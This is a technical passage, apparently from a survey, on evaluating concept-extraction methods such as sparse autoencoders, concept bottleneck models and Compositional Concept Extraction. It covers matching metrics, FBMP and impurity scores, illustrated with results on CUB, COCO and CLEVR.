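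Ramaswamy and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases in practice. One method they tested explained the scene "bathroom" through the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. Probes detected all five concepts less well than the scene itself, with adjusted average precision of 9.6 to 39.9 per cent for the concepts and 43.3 per cent for "bathroom". It would be odd for a model to recognise bathrooms by first recognising objects it detects less well, and they infer that such explanations sometimes pick up correlations instead of causes. The argument isn't conclusive, since several weak cues can add up to a strong one, but it means a reference vector can't establish whether the model uses a concept.

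### A cone instead of a single vector

Comparing one extracted vector with one reference can be too strict for SAEs. An SAE may have no latent for "red" but one for "red sphere" and another for "red cube", which together are enough to recover red. To allow for this, Rocchi and colleagues (2025) train a CBM on the same embeddings as the SAE and use the weight vectors of its concept layer as references. They then test whether the SAE's concept vectors can be combined to produce these references.

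An SAE's activations are never negative, so the combinations may add concept vectors but not subtract them. All the vectors that can be built in this way from d₁, …, dₖ form a cone:

C = {α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ : every αⱼ ≥ 0}

The CBM's vectors span a cone of their own, and the question is how far the SAE's cone contains it. For each CBM vector v, Rocchi and colleagues find the weights αⱼ ≥ 0 that minimise

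‖v − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ αⱼ

The first term measures how far the combination is from v, and the second favours combinations of only a few concepts. If v̂ᵢ is the best combination for the CBM vector vᵢ, the overall score, called coverage, is

coverage = Σ ‖v̂ᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

A coverage near 1 means the SAE's vectors can rebuild almost all of the CBM's vectors. In the running example, the latents for red sphere and red cube point along c + s and c − s. Adding half of each gives c, so red gets full coverage, apart from the small effect of the penalty. But neither latent represents red alone, and each has a cosine of only 0.71 with c. Rocchi and colleagues use a similar pair of vectors to prove that containment doesn't imply a match between individual concepts.

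They therefore add other measures. Geometric alignment finds each SAE vector's strongest correlation with any CBM vector, ignoring the sign, and averages the results over the SAE's dictionary. A large SAE can score badly even if it has a perfect match for every labelled attribute, because its many other latents bring the average down. Activation alignment makes the same comparison using concept scores across images instead of vectors. A regression score, R², measures how well a linear formula can predict all the CBM's concept scores from the SAE's activations, and it can be perfect even if no single latent resembles any CBM concept.

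Coverage is a risky metric to use on its own. With ResNet-50 embeddings of CUB, a trained SAE had a coverage of 0.25 and an untrained one had 0.65. The untrained SAE's coverage was higher because random vectors spread widely and span a larger cone. The trained SAE did better on R² and on the combined alignment score.

The results also depend on how the CBM is trained and how many concepts it lists. Rocchi and colleagues compared a joint CBM, which learns the concepts and the species together, with a sequential one, which learns the concepts first and then keeps them fixed. On CUB, switching from the joint to the sequential version raised the coverage of a standard SAE from 0.70 to 0.83, but lowered that of an SAE that allows only a fixed number of active latents from 0.18 to 0.12. The ranking of the six SAE designs by coverage stayed the same, so comparisons between designs look more reliable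 than the absolute figures. In a test with photographs of huskies and wolves, cutting the CBM's list from 70 concepts to 35 lowered the coverage of an unchanged SAE from 0.71 to 0.57.

Using a cone allows for concepts that an SAE has split up, but the reference vectors still have problems. The CBM's vectors are essentially probe weights, and joint training also favours vectors that help identify the species. For CUB, Rocchi and colleagues trained the CBM on 168 attributes with class-level labels decided by majority vote. If the vote assigns two attributes to exactly the same species, their training labels are identical, so a sequential CBM has no basis for giving them different vectors, even if the underlying model represents them separately.

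## Matching discovered concepts to labelled ones

An unsupervised extractor doesn't name its concepts, so evaluators must decide which one, if any, stands for a labelled attribute such as red before they can measure how well the extractor found it. They score how well each concept fits each attribute, then apply a rule that uses the scores to match concepts to attributes.

### Measuring the fit of one pair

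Let v be a concept vector and r the reference vector for an attribute. Let aᵢ be the concept score of image i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the image has the attribute and 0 if not. Four measures are common:

- Cosine similarity: the cosine of the angle between v and r
- Pearson correlation: Σ(aᵢ − ā)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²), where ā and ȳ are averages over the images
- ROC-AUC: the probability that a random image with the attribute has a higher concept score than a random image without it, with ties counting as half
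- F1: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the images on which the concept is on and the attribute present, FP those with only the concept, and FN those with only the attribute

Cosine similarity compares the directions of concept vectors and doesn't measure which images activate the concept. An SAE latent's concept vector comes from the decoder, but the encoder determines when the latent activates. A latent's vector can therefore match the reference vector for red exactly even if the latent activates on only one red image in ten. The other three measures need no reference vector, but they can't detect when a concept vector sorts the images correctly but points in the wrong direction.

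Pearson correlation ignores the scale and average level of the scores, but it falls when scores vary among images with the same label. Suppose a concept scores 4 and 1 on two red images and 0 on two blue ones. It separates the colours perfectly, so its ROC-AUC is 1, and so is its F1 if any score above zero counts as on. Its Pearson correlation with the label is only 0.76, because the two red images got different scores.

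ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and when an attribute is rare it can be very high even if many of a latent's activations are wrong. For example, if 10 of 1,000 images have the attribute and a latent activates equally strongly on those 10 and on 10 others, half of its activations are wrong. Its ROC-AUC is still 0.995, because the 10 false positives are only about 1% of the 990 images without the attribute. Its F1 is 0.67 and its Pearson correlation is 0.70.

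F1 doesn't measure how strongly a latent is on, and it doesn't count images where the latent is correctly off. As a result, a poor match can score high on a common attribute. If an attribute is present in a share p of the images, a latent that is on for every image gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.67 when p is 50 per cent and 0.95 when p is 90 per cent.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such metrics on units from vision and language models. In one test they deleted half of an attribute's positive labels at random, which should lower the score of a correct match. Pearson correlation fell noticeably for 99 per cent of units and F1 for 94 per cent, but ROC-AUC, computed as above, fell noticeably for only 53 per cent. All three metrics passed the opposite test, in which they doubled the number of positive labels at random.

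A second experiment is closer to the matching problem. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known function, such as the outputs of a classifier, and checked whether each metric ranked the correct pairs of unit and concept above the incorrect ones. The average scores were 0.88 for Pearson correlation, 0.81 for F1 and 0.76 for ROC-AUC, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. They suggest that F1 loses information by reducing each activation to on or off, and that no single threshold suits every unit.

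Pearson correlation also depends on how the attributes are related in the test images. Suppose an extractor blends colour and shape into one concept whose score is their sum, with each coded as +1 or −1. If the two have a correlation of ρ in the dataset, the blended concept's correlation with colour is

(1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ)

The blended concept scores 0.71 when colour and shape are independent. If 90 per cent of red objects are spheres and 90 per cent of blue ones are cubes, ρ is 0.8 and the same concept scores 0.95. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) uses examples of this kind to criticise the mean correlation coefficient, which averages the Pearson correlation over matched pairs. The criticism applies to tests such as the one in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which increases the correlation between known concepts in the training data and checks whether the coefficient stays high.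 Comparing these coefficients is fair only if the correlation in the test images stays fixed.

### Best match and one-to-one assignment

The simplest rule gives each attribute the concept that fits it best. Nothing stops two attributes from choosing the same concept, as in this made-up case:

| | Red | Sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Concept 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Best match pairs both attributes with concept 1, for an average of 0.85. Concept 1 may be a blend of red and sphere, even though this average looks good.

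One-to-one assignment matches each concept with at most one attribute. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from 1955, finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. Here it pairs red with concept 2 and sphere with concept 1, for an average of 0.75. Pairing red with concept 1, its best match, would give a lower total, with 0.9 for red and 0.1 for sphere. The result for red therefore depends on which other attributes are in the test.

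*SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) uses this algorithm to name the concepts its extractor finds in CLIP. It computes the mean embedding of each image class, compares it with every concept vector, and chooses the assignment with the highest total cosine similarity. This version pairs every concept with exactly one class, so it needs equal numbers of both. An SAE with 4,096 latents would have 3,784 left over after one-to-one matching with CUB's 312 attributes.

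Best match can also run in the other direction, with each concept matched to its closest attribute. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial features, matches each latent to its closest true feature and averages F1 over the latents. Korznikov and colleagues instead find the nearest latent for each feature. Their approach rewards an SAE for covering the listed features, even if most of its latents are noise. Starting from the latents penalises every latent without a good match, as does the geometric alignment of Rocchi and colleagues. That penalty is reasonable only when the list of true features is complete.

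These choices can be combined in several ways, even within one study. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports both a Hungarian assignment based on the cosine between vectors and a best match based on when latents switch on. The Hungarian assignment ignores the sign of the cosine, so a vector pointing directly away from a feature counts as a perfect match.

### Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit

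Neither rule works well when an SAE has split "red" into "red sphere" and "red cube". In a balanced dataset, each of these latents activates on only half of the red images, so its F1 is 0.67. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute with a small group of latents.

Testing every possible group would take too long. A dictionary of 4,096 latents contains about 11 billion groups of three, and the search would have to be repeated for every attribute. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), adds one latent at a time. It represents the attribute and each latent as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit per image. A latent's digit is 1 if its activation is above zero. The algorithm then runs as follows:

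1. Copy the attribute into a second row, the residual, which marks the positive images that still need a latent.
2. Start with an approximation of all zeros and an empty group.
3. Find the latent that best fits the residual, according to a score called F_β.
4. Set the residual to 0 wherever this latent is on (residual AND NOT latent).
5. Set the approximation to 1 wherever this latent is on (approximation OR latent).
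6. Compute the F1 between the new approximation and the full attribute. If it is no higher than before, leave the latent out and stop.
7. Otherwise add the latent to the group and go back to step 3, until the group reaches its maximum size k.

The score in step 3 combines precision P, the share of the latent's images that have the attribute, with recall R, the share of the attribute's images that the latent catches:

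F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. Klotz and colleagues recommend β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight, because combining latents with OR can add images that the first one missed but can never remove a false alarm.

Suppose there are eight images and the attribute is 11110000, so only the first four have it. The SAE has three latents:

| Latent | On for | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5, first round | F0.5, second round |
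|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11000000 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| B | 00110001 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| C | 11101100 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.23 |

A and C tie for the best F1 of any single latent, at 0.67. The algorithm picks A, which has the higher F0.5 because it has no false alarms. The residual becomes 00110000, which B fits best in the second round. The union of A and B is 11110001, which covers all four positive images with one false alarm and has an F1 of 0.89. The residual is now empty, and adding C would lower the F1 to 0.73, so the algorithm stops.

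With β = 1, A and C tie in the first round. If the algorithm picked C, it would then add B and finish at 0.73, because adding latents cannot remove C's two false alarms. C's low score in the second round of the table comes instead from its overlap with A on the first two images, which the residual treats as errors even though the overlap would not harm the union. Penalising overlap steers the search towards latents that complement one another, but the search can still miss the best group because it never revises an earlier choice.

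The overall result, MATCHScore, is the average F1 between each attribute and its group's union. The paper's formula has AND where the algorithm has OR. This looks like a mistake, since A and B are never on for the same image, so AND would give all zeros and an F1 of 0.

### Larger dictionaries and lucky matches

The best match found by chance improves as the dictionary grows. Suppose each latent is on for four of the eight images, chosen at random. There are 70 ways to choose four images from eight, so a single latent has a 1 in 70 chance of matching 11110000 perfectly. Among 128 such latents, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 84 per cent.

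Perfect matches by luck are very unlikely with thousands of images, but the best score still rises with the number of attempts. Klotz and colleagues measured this on SAEs with random, untrained weights. The raw matching scores climbed steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both image sets and with both models they studied. They therefore report a corrected score:

ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore − MATCHScore of an untrained SAE

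The untrained SAE goes through the same matching procedure. If an SAE with 4,096 latents scored 0.45 and its untrained counterpart 0.20, the corrected score would be 0.25. A smaller SAE that scored 0.40 against a baseline of 0.10 would have a higher corrected score, 0.30.

Some of the baseline's matches aren't due to chance, because an untrained SAE still receives real embeddings. Images with similar embeddings tend to activate the same latents, so these matches reflect structure that the model itself has learned. Subtracting the baseline shows what SAE training added on average, but not which individual matches are accidental. To find those, an evaluator could choose the matches on one set of images and score them on another. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend a similar separation for tests of neuron explanations.

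### Results on CUB and COCO

Klotz and colleagues took embeddings from the last layer of two vision models: CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They trained SAEs separately on CUB and COCO, in six dictionary sizes from 128 to 4,096 latents and four designs:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each image.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a batch of images, so some images can use more latents than others.
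- Matryoshka arranges the dictionary in nested groups, so that the smaller groups must also be able to rebuild the embedding.
- JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

The first three designs were limited to 32 active latents per image, roughly the number of attributes in a CUB image. The labels were CUB's full list of attributes and COCO's object types. FBMP could assign up to three latents to each attribute, and the researchers compared these matches with the best single latent by F1.

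FBMP scored higher than the best single latent for every SAE design on both image sets, and β = 0.5 generally gave the highest scores. Some advantage is unsurprising because a group of three latents has more freedom than a single latent, although the untrained baseline had the same freedom. FBMP also scored higher than a cruder way of forming groups, which is a more informative comparison. On COCO, taking the ten latents with the highest individual F1 gave Matryoshka SAEs corrected scores of 0.08 and 0.16, for dictionaries of 256 and 2,048 latents. FBMP scored 0.34 and 0.40 with groups of up to ten latents.

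The best dictionary size depended on the design. On CUB with CLIP embeddings, Matryoshka peaked at 256 latents and BatchTopK at 512, while TopK improved up to 2,048 and JumpReLU was still improving at 4,096. Matryoshka and BatchTopK also became worse at rebuilding unseen CUB embeddings as they grew, which suggests overfitting to a small collection. On COCO, scores generally held steady or improved as dictionaries grew. But a better match did not always mean a better concept, because larger TopK dictionaries matched CUB labels more closely but responded less reliably when a single attribute in an image changed.

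Scores were higher on COCO than on CUB, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to COCO's shorter list of broader and more distinct categories. COCO categories such as giraffe and toaster are easier to tell apart than CUB labels such as orange back and orange belly.

On CUB with CLIP embeddings, all the SAEs scored well below supervised linear probes. The researchers trained one probe per attribute on the original embeddings and scored its yes-or-no output in the same way. The gap shows that the embeddings contain attribute information that no small group of latents isolates. It doesn't show that the SAE missed concepts the model uses, since a probe can predict an attribute by adding and subtracting many weak cues. The probe is also trained on the labels, unlike the SAE.

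Klotz and colleagues also tried a matching method that uses activation strength. It was competitive on COCO at small and moderate dictionary sizes but scored close to zero on CUB. Oikarinen and colleagues, by contrast, found that continuous measures identify concepts better than binary ones. The two results may not conflict, because an SAE latent has a natural off state at zero, which an ordinary neuron may lack, and MATCHScore itself ignores strength, so the comparison favours the binary method. Klotz and colleagues defend ignoring strength because they want the score to penalise a latent that represents one concept when weakly active and another when strongly active.

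### Split, merged and unlabelled concepts

FBMP can repair one kind of split, such as joining "red sphere" and "red cube" into "red", because every red object belongs to one of the two. It can't build "red sphere" from separate latents for "red" and "sphere", because their union also includes red cubes and blue spheres. In the four-object example, the "red" latent by itself has an F1 of 0.67 with "red sphere". Adding the "sphere" latent lowers the F1 to 0.5, whereas joining the two with AND would raise it to 1.

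This matters for CUB, where most attributes combine a body part with a colour or pattern. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with the example of a "striped belly" that an SAE has split into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. An OR of those two latents would be on for every visible belly and every striped wing. A model that represents birds as combinations of parts and patterns could therefore score poorly on matching because the procedure cannot express the combination.

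Large groups create the opposite problem. If an SAE had one latent per species and none for any colour or pattern, joining the latents for all the black-winged species would still reproduce the class-level label "black wings" exactly. The limit of three latents prevents this for most attributes. If ten equally common species had black wings, three of these latents would reach an F1 of only 0.46. When Klotz and colleagues raised the limit to 20 for one SAE, half of the CUB attributes used five latents or fewer and only a few used more than ten. They consider groups that large hard to interpret and a sign that the SAE hasn't properly learned the attribute.

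Merged concepts are harder to spot, because a blended latent can fit several labels moderately well. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most strongly activated the matched latents showed birds with orange on their underparts. The latents apparently represented orange regardless of where it appeared on the bird. Some attributes, such as "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat", could reasonably share a latent for yellow. But a best-match score doesn't show how many attributes rely on the same latent, so counting the distinct latents among the matches would help.

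Sometimes the model itself has merged the concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained concept bottleneck models without concept labels on scenes from a version of CLEVR. Logical rules sorted the scenes into three classes, one of which required a large cube and a large cylinder. The researchers then used the Hungarian algorithm with Pearson correlation to match the learned concepts to the true attributes. The models predicted the classes with an F1 of 0.99, but the F1 for the matched concepts was between 0.19 and 0.25.

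The matching procedure works in at least some cases, since it gave a concept F1 of 0.99 on a task of adding two handwritten digits, where a model must learn the digits to get the sums right. The CLEVR rules constrain the concepts less. For example, none of them mentions red or green, so a model can treat the two as one colour without doing worse on the task. Bortolotti and colleagues measured heavy merging of this kind, so the low score was correct: the models had not learned the labelled concepts. They also point out that a one-to-one assignment is certain to recover the true pairing only if each learned concept corresponds to a single true one. When concepts are mixed, the algorithm still returns a complete set of pairs, but the names may mean little.

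Best match also pairs every attribute with a latent, even when the match is poor. For example, very few birds in CUB have purple underparts, and none of the four images that most strongly activated the latents matched to that attribute showed a bird with them. Requiring a minimum score would leave such attributes unmatched, but the evaluator would have to set it in advance and allow for how common each attribute is.

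A concept with no label can't be matched correctly. When the matching starts from the attributes, most such concepts are left out of the score. This would happen to the concept of a bird held in a hand, which Stein and colleagues found in CUB. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of their unmatched latents represent backgrounds or low-level visual features that matter to the model.

Matching can also give an unlabelled concept the name of a label that tends to accompany it. For example, the four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to COCO's "sports ball" all showed tennis scenes, but not all of them contained a visible ball. COCO has no label for tennis as an activity, so the matching procedure could only record the latent as an imperfect detector of balls, even though it may represent tennis well.

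## Scoring a whole set of concepts

Every labelled attribute can have a well-matched concept while the set as a whole is poor. Two concepts may largely duplicate each other, the score for one attribute may reveal another, or the vectors may not combine properly. In the four-object example, the blue vector (−1, −0.9) sorted the images perfectly but also pointed partly towards "sphere", so combining it with red could give a red sphere. Several studies have therefore proposed scores for whole sets, and this vector is useful for checking what each score can detect.

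### Compositional Concept Extraction

Stein and colleagues tested their own extractor, Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), against older ones. In their reference vectors, colours were roughly at right angles to shapes but not to one another, and they designed CCE around this pattern. PCA makes all its vectors perpendicular, even those for two colours, while the other older extractors don't require any right angles. CCE looks for a whole property at once, such as colour, and gives it its own subspace, a flat slice of the embedding space with fewer dimensions.

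The user chooses the number of properties M, the number of concepts per property K and the dimension of each subspace. CCE then works as follows:

1. Choose a starting subspace, stored as a matrix P whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.
2. Project the embeddings Z into the subspace (ZP) and sort them into K groups by direction. The centres of the groups are the candidate concepts.
3. Keep the groups fixed and adjust the subspace slightly, so that the groups become tighter and move further apart.
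4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result settles, then save the K centres as concept vectors.
5. Remove the subspace from every embedding (Z − ZPPᵀ) and start again, until there are M sets of concepts.

If the first pass on CLEVR finds the colours, step 5 deletes the colour subspace, and the next pass has to find something else, such as the shapes. The vectors from different passes are perpendicular by construction.

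Step 3 tries to increase this quantity:

Sil(ZP, L) + Σₖ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ)

L records which embedding belongs to which group, and Sil is the silhouette score, which is high when embeddings lie close to their own group and far from the others. Cₖ is the centre of group k in the subspace, and Ĉₖ is the average of that group's original embeddings. Stein and colleagues added the second term because the method could otherwise overfit, finding groups that were well separated in the subspace but whose centres had little meaning in the full space.

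CCE is slow. It took 191 seconds on the 1,001 CLEVR images, while PCA took about a tenth of a second.

### Three scores

Stein and colleagues tested PCA, ACE, a matrix factorisation similar to CRAFT's (semi-NMF) and dictionary learning, which rebuilds each embedding from a learned set of vectors. They also tested the Concept Transformer, which learns concepts while it trains a classifier, and a set of random vectors. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compares concept extraction methods by how many concepts they use per input. Clustering uses very few, PCA uses many, and non-negative factorisation falls in between.

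They scored each set in three ways. The simplest is the average cosine between each reference vector rᵢ and the extracted vector vᵢ that stands for the same attribute:

mean cosine = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, rᵢ)

The second score repeats the combination test that Stein and colleagues ran on the references. For "red sphere", a linear model computes

ŷ = w₁ s(z, v_red) + w₂ s(z, v_sphere) + b

and ranks the images by ŷ. Average precision takes the rank of each true red sphere, works out what share of the images down to that rank are red spheres, and averages these shares. The result is then averaged over all the combinations.

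The third, which Stein and colleagues call the compositionality score, is a reconstruction error, so lower is better:

error = min (1/|D|) Σ_z ‖z − Σᵢ Λ_{z,i} vᵢ‖, with every Λ_{z,i} ≥ 0

For each image in the dataset D, the inner sum covers only its labelled concepts. A red sphere's embedding must come from the red and sphere vectors alone, though the weights Λ can differ between images.

Only the first score penalizes the leaning blue vector, whose cosine with the true direction for blue is 0.74. Its reconstruction error is zero because one part blue plus 0.1 parts sphere gives the blue sphere exactly, and one part blue plus 1.9 parts cube gives the blue cube. Its average precision is also perfect, because the linear model can choose weights that compensate for the lean. Reconstruction error and average precision don't detect the fault in the example because they test only whether the right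 concepts can produce the right combination, not whether the wrong concepts can produce it too.

### Results on CLEVR, birds and statements

The table gives the results for CLIP embeddings of the single-object CLEVR images and the 261 bird photographs.

| Method | CLEVR: cosine | CLEVR: average precision | CLEVR: error | Birds: cosine | Birds: average precision | Birds: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
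| Reference vectors | 1 | 1.000 | 3.162 | 1 | 0.808 | 0.462 |
| CCE | 0.992 | 1.000 | 3.163 | 0.770 | 0.648 | 0.459 |
| PCA | 0.580 | 0.981 | 3.684 | 0.503 | 0.663 | 0.472 |
| ACE | 0.728 | 0.834 | 3.474 | 0.719 | 0.651 | 0.496 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.745 | 0.891 | 3.367 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.498 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.732 | 0.780 | 3.716 | 0.696 | 0.629 | 0.495 |
| Concept Transformer | 0.044 | 0.575 | 4.929 | 0.066 | 0.510 | 0.545 |
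| Random vectors | 0.059 | 0.568 | 4.925 | 0.043 | 0.445 | 0.545 |

On CLEVR, CCE scores highest on all three measures and almost equals the reference vectors. The order of the other methods depends on the measure. Dictionary learning has a higher cosine than PCA (0.745 against 0.580) but a lower average precision (0.891 against 0.981). Stein and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test with two other image models. With a vision transformer, dictionary learning scored 0.70 against PCA's 0.64 on cosine, and 0.80 against 0.90 on average precision. With ResNet-50, it scored 0.68 against 0.58 on cosine, and 0.71 against 0.90 on average precision.

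PCA's vectors are all perpendicular, so they can't point along the references for all three colours, which add up to zero. PCA can therefore score badly on matching the references, but its vectors still put the images in nearly the right order, with an ROC-AUC of at least 0.97 for every colour and shape. Dictionary learning separated the shapes almost perfectly but reached only 0.76 to 0.80 on the colours. A model with a poor score for "red" can't reliably pick out red spheres.

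This breakdown also weakens one of the study's arguments. The study used semi-NMF, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.907, as its example of concepts that separate images well but combine badly. But the shapes scored about 1.00 and the colours only about 0.82, so semi-NMF may have combined badly because its concepts didn't capture the colours. Some of them separated combinations such as "green cube" perfectly, so the method had apparently merged colour with shape. The four-object example still proves that good separation doesn't guarantee good composition, but semi-NMF is not a clear case of this in practice.

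On the birds, CCE leads on cosine and error but comes fourth on average precision. That ranking means little, because the top four methods are within 0.015 of one another, and CCE, ACE and dictionary learning each varied by about 0.01 between runs. On the true-or-false statements, CCE leads on cosine (0.804) and error, while ACE is slightly ahead on average precision, 0.551 to 0.545. So CCE's advantage in predicting combinations appears only on plain rendered objects.

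The reconstruction error is hard to interpret by itself, because it depends on the length of the embeddings. Compared with random vectors, the reference vectors reduce it by 36 per cent on CLEVR but only 15 per cent on the birds, so most of a bird's embedding reflects something other than the labelled colour and size. Extracted concepts can also fit the embeddings better than the reference vectors, which are supposed to be the right answer. CCE has a lower error than the references on the birds, and CCE, dictionary learning and ACE all do on the statements. Gordon and colleagues also want a set of concepts to rebuild the embeddings, but they require as well that each input need few concepts and that each concept have a clear meaning, which they check by removing and swapping concepts.

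The study's appendix gives more reasons for caution. In its tests of variants of CCE, the full method had an error of 3.41 on CLEVR, with a spread of 0.18, which is worse than dictionary learning's 3.367 in the main comparison. For the statements, the cosines for individual concepts average 0.89 for dictionary learning and 0.83 for CCE, but in the main table CCE is well ahead, with 0.804 to dictionary learning's 0.686. In the ROC-AUC table for the birds, random vectors score higher than CCE, and semi-NMF scores between 0.07 and 0.17, far below chance. Some rows of that table are probably mislabelled. The CLEVR result is the most secure because it was consistent across three models.

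Stein and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the concept scores for four full datasets. They write that CCE eventually outperforms all the unsupervised baselines, but in their table it trails two of them on news articles, with 61.7 per cent accuracy against 62.2 for semi-NMF and 62.0 for PCA. CCE came first on CUB, skin lesions and statements, each time by less than one percentage point. On CUB it scored 76.5 per cent and semi-NMF 75.8.

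### Whether the test favours CCE

CCE makes its vectors for different properties perpendicular. The reference vectors used to score it are also nearly perpendicular, which could explain part of its lead on cosine similarity.

CCE's objective is also directly tied to the references, which are average embeddings. Its second term pulls each concept vector towards the average embedding of its group, so once CCE has grouped the images by colour, its vector for red is bound to lie close to the reference for red. When Stein and colleagues removed this term, the mean cosine on CLEVR fell from 0.99 to 0.78, just above dictionary learning, but average precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. The high cosine therefore shows that CCE sorted the images correctly without labels. It is weaker evidence that CCE's vectors are closer than other extractors' to the directions the model uses, because the average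 is only one possible reference.

The settings also gave CCE some help. On CLEVR, Stein and colleagues asked for three properties with three concepts each. The labels cover two properties, colour and shape, with three values each, so they asked for the right number of values but one property too many. For the statements, they asked for groups of four, two and three concepts, which include the correct sizes for truth (two) and topic (three). For the birds, they asked for four groups of five, although the labels form two groups of three, and CCE's cosine was lower than on CLEVR. The bird photographs differ from CLEVR in many other ways, so the settings may not be the reason. But a user without labels wouldn't know which sizes to ask for.

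Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later examined the assumption behind CCE more closely than the CCE work did. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, they prove that a structure like the one CCE assumes is necessary under certain conditions. Suppose linear probes trained on some combinations of yes-or-no properties work on all the others, and give the same predictions whichever valid set of combinations they were trained on. With standard training, each embedding must then be a sum of parts, one per property, and the shift caused by changing one property must be at right angles to the shift caused by changing another.

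They then measured how closely real models fit this description. They took models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, computed one average vector for each value of each property, and checked how well the sums of these vectors reproduced the embeddings:

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − Σᵢuᵢ‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here f(x) is an image's embedding, f̄ is the average embedding, and the uᵢ are the vectors for the image's own values. Uselis and colleagues first restricted the embeddings to the directions that probes use and rescaled them, so that a few large directions wouldn't dominate. The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Probes also recognised unseen combinations better in models with a higher R².

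The average cosine between directions for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. Training is therefore at least partly responsible for the near-right angles, which supports CCE's design. But a purely additive account explains only about half of the relevant variation, even on datasets with clean combinations of attributes. An extractor that matched additive references perfectly would still miss effects specific to particular combinations.

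*LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar additive assumption into its own image model. The model represents each object as one vector made up of separate parts for factors such as colour and shape. It infers all the parts together, whereas CCE removes one property before looking for the next. Gandhi and colleagues score the parts with DCI, a measure from disentanglement research.

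### Impurity scores

Disentanglement measures typically give high scores to a representation in which each unit follows one factor of the data and is unrelated to the others. This suits dSprites, whose factors vary independently, but works poorly for CUB. Many bird attributes occur together, so a model that represents them correctly will have correlated concept scores. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) instead test whether a concept reveals more about the other attributes than its own true label would.

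Their oracle impurity score (OIS) starts with a table of k rows and k columns for k attributes. To fill in row i and column j, a small neural network learns to predict attribute j from concept i alone, and its ROC-AUC goes into the table. A second table uses the true labels in place of the concepts. If π̂ is the first table and π the second, then

OIS = (2/k) ‖π̂ − π‖

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1, because no entry should differ by more than 0.5.

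This score can detect the leaning blue vector. With the correct vector, both blue objects have a concept score of 0.71 and both red ones −0.71, so the score doesn't depend on shape. With the leaning vector, the blue sphere scores 1.00, the blue cube 0.05, the red sphere −0.05 and the red cube −1.00. A network can learn to predict shape from these four values, although from the true label "blue" it could only guess and would be right half the time. For a set containing only the leaning blue vector and a correct one for sphere, one entry of the table is off by 0.5, and the OIS is 0.5.

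If 90 per cent of the blue objects were spheres and 90 per cent of the red objects were cubes, the label "blue" would already predict shape with an ROC-AUC of 0.9. The same leak would then add only 0.1, and the OIS would fall to 0.1. Allowing for correlation makes the score usable on data such as CUB, but it also makes leaks between closely related attributes hard to detect.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS on artificial concepts, using 3,000 examples with five mildly correlated yes-or-no attributes. In the pure version, a concept score was a random number from 0.95 to 1 if the attribute was present and from 0 to 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 narrow bands and used the choice of band to record the other four attributes. The OIS rose from 0.05 for the pure concepts to 0.23 for the impure ones. Four disentanglement measures barely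 changed; DCI, for instance, fell from 99.99 to 99.50 per cent.

But 0.23 is low for this case, because each impure concept encodes all five attributes exactly. If the networks had decoded them perfectly, the OIS would have been about 0.75. The networks evidently recovered only part of the information, so a low OIS doesn't rule out a leak that a small network can't easily learn to decode.

Information about an attribute can also be spread over several concepts, each of which contains little of it alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) is meant to detect this. For each attribute, it sets aside the concepts whose correlation with the attribute exceeds a threshold β, and a classifier predicts the attribute from the rest. The score averages the classifier's ROC-AUC over all attributes and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value of 0.5 should mean that the remaining concepts contain no information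 about the attributes. In the artificial test, however, the pure concepts already scored 0.66 and the impure ones 0.72, probably because the five attributes were correlated and the NIS doesn't subtract the information that true labels contain about one another.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that the NIS tended to fall as leakage rose in the pairs of models it compared, and judges the score unsuitable for measuring leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses both impurity scores.

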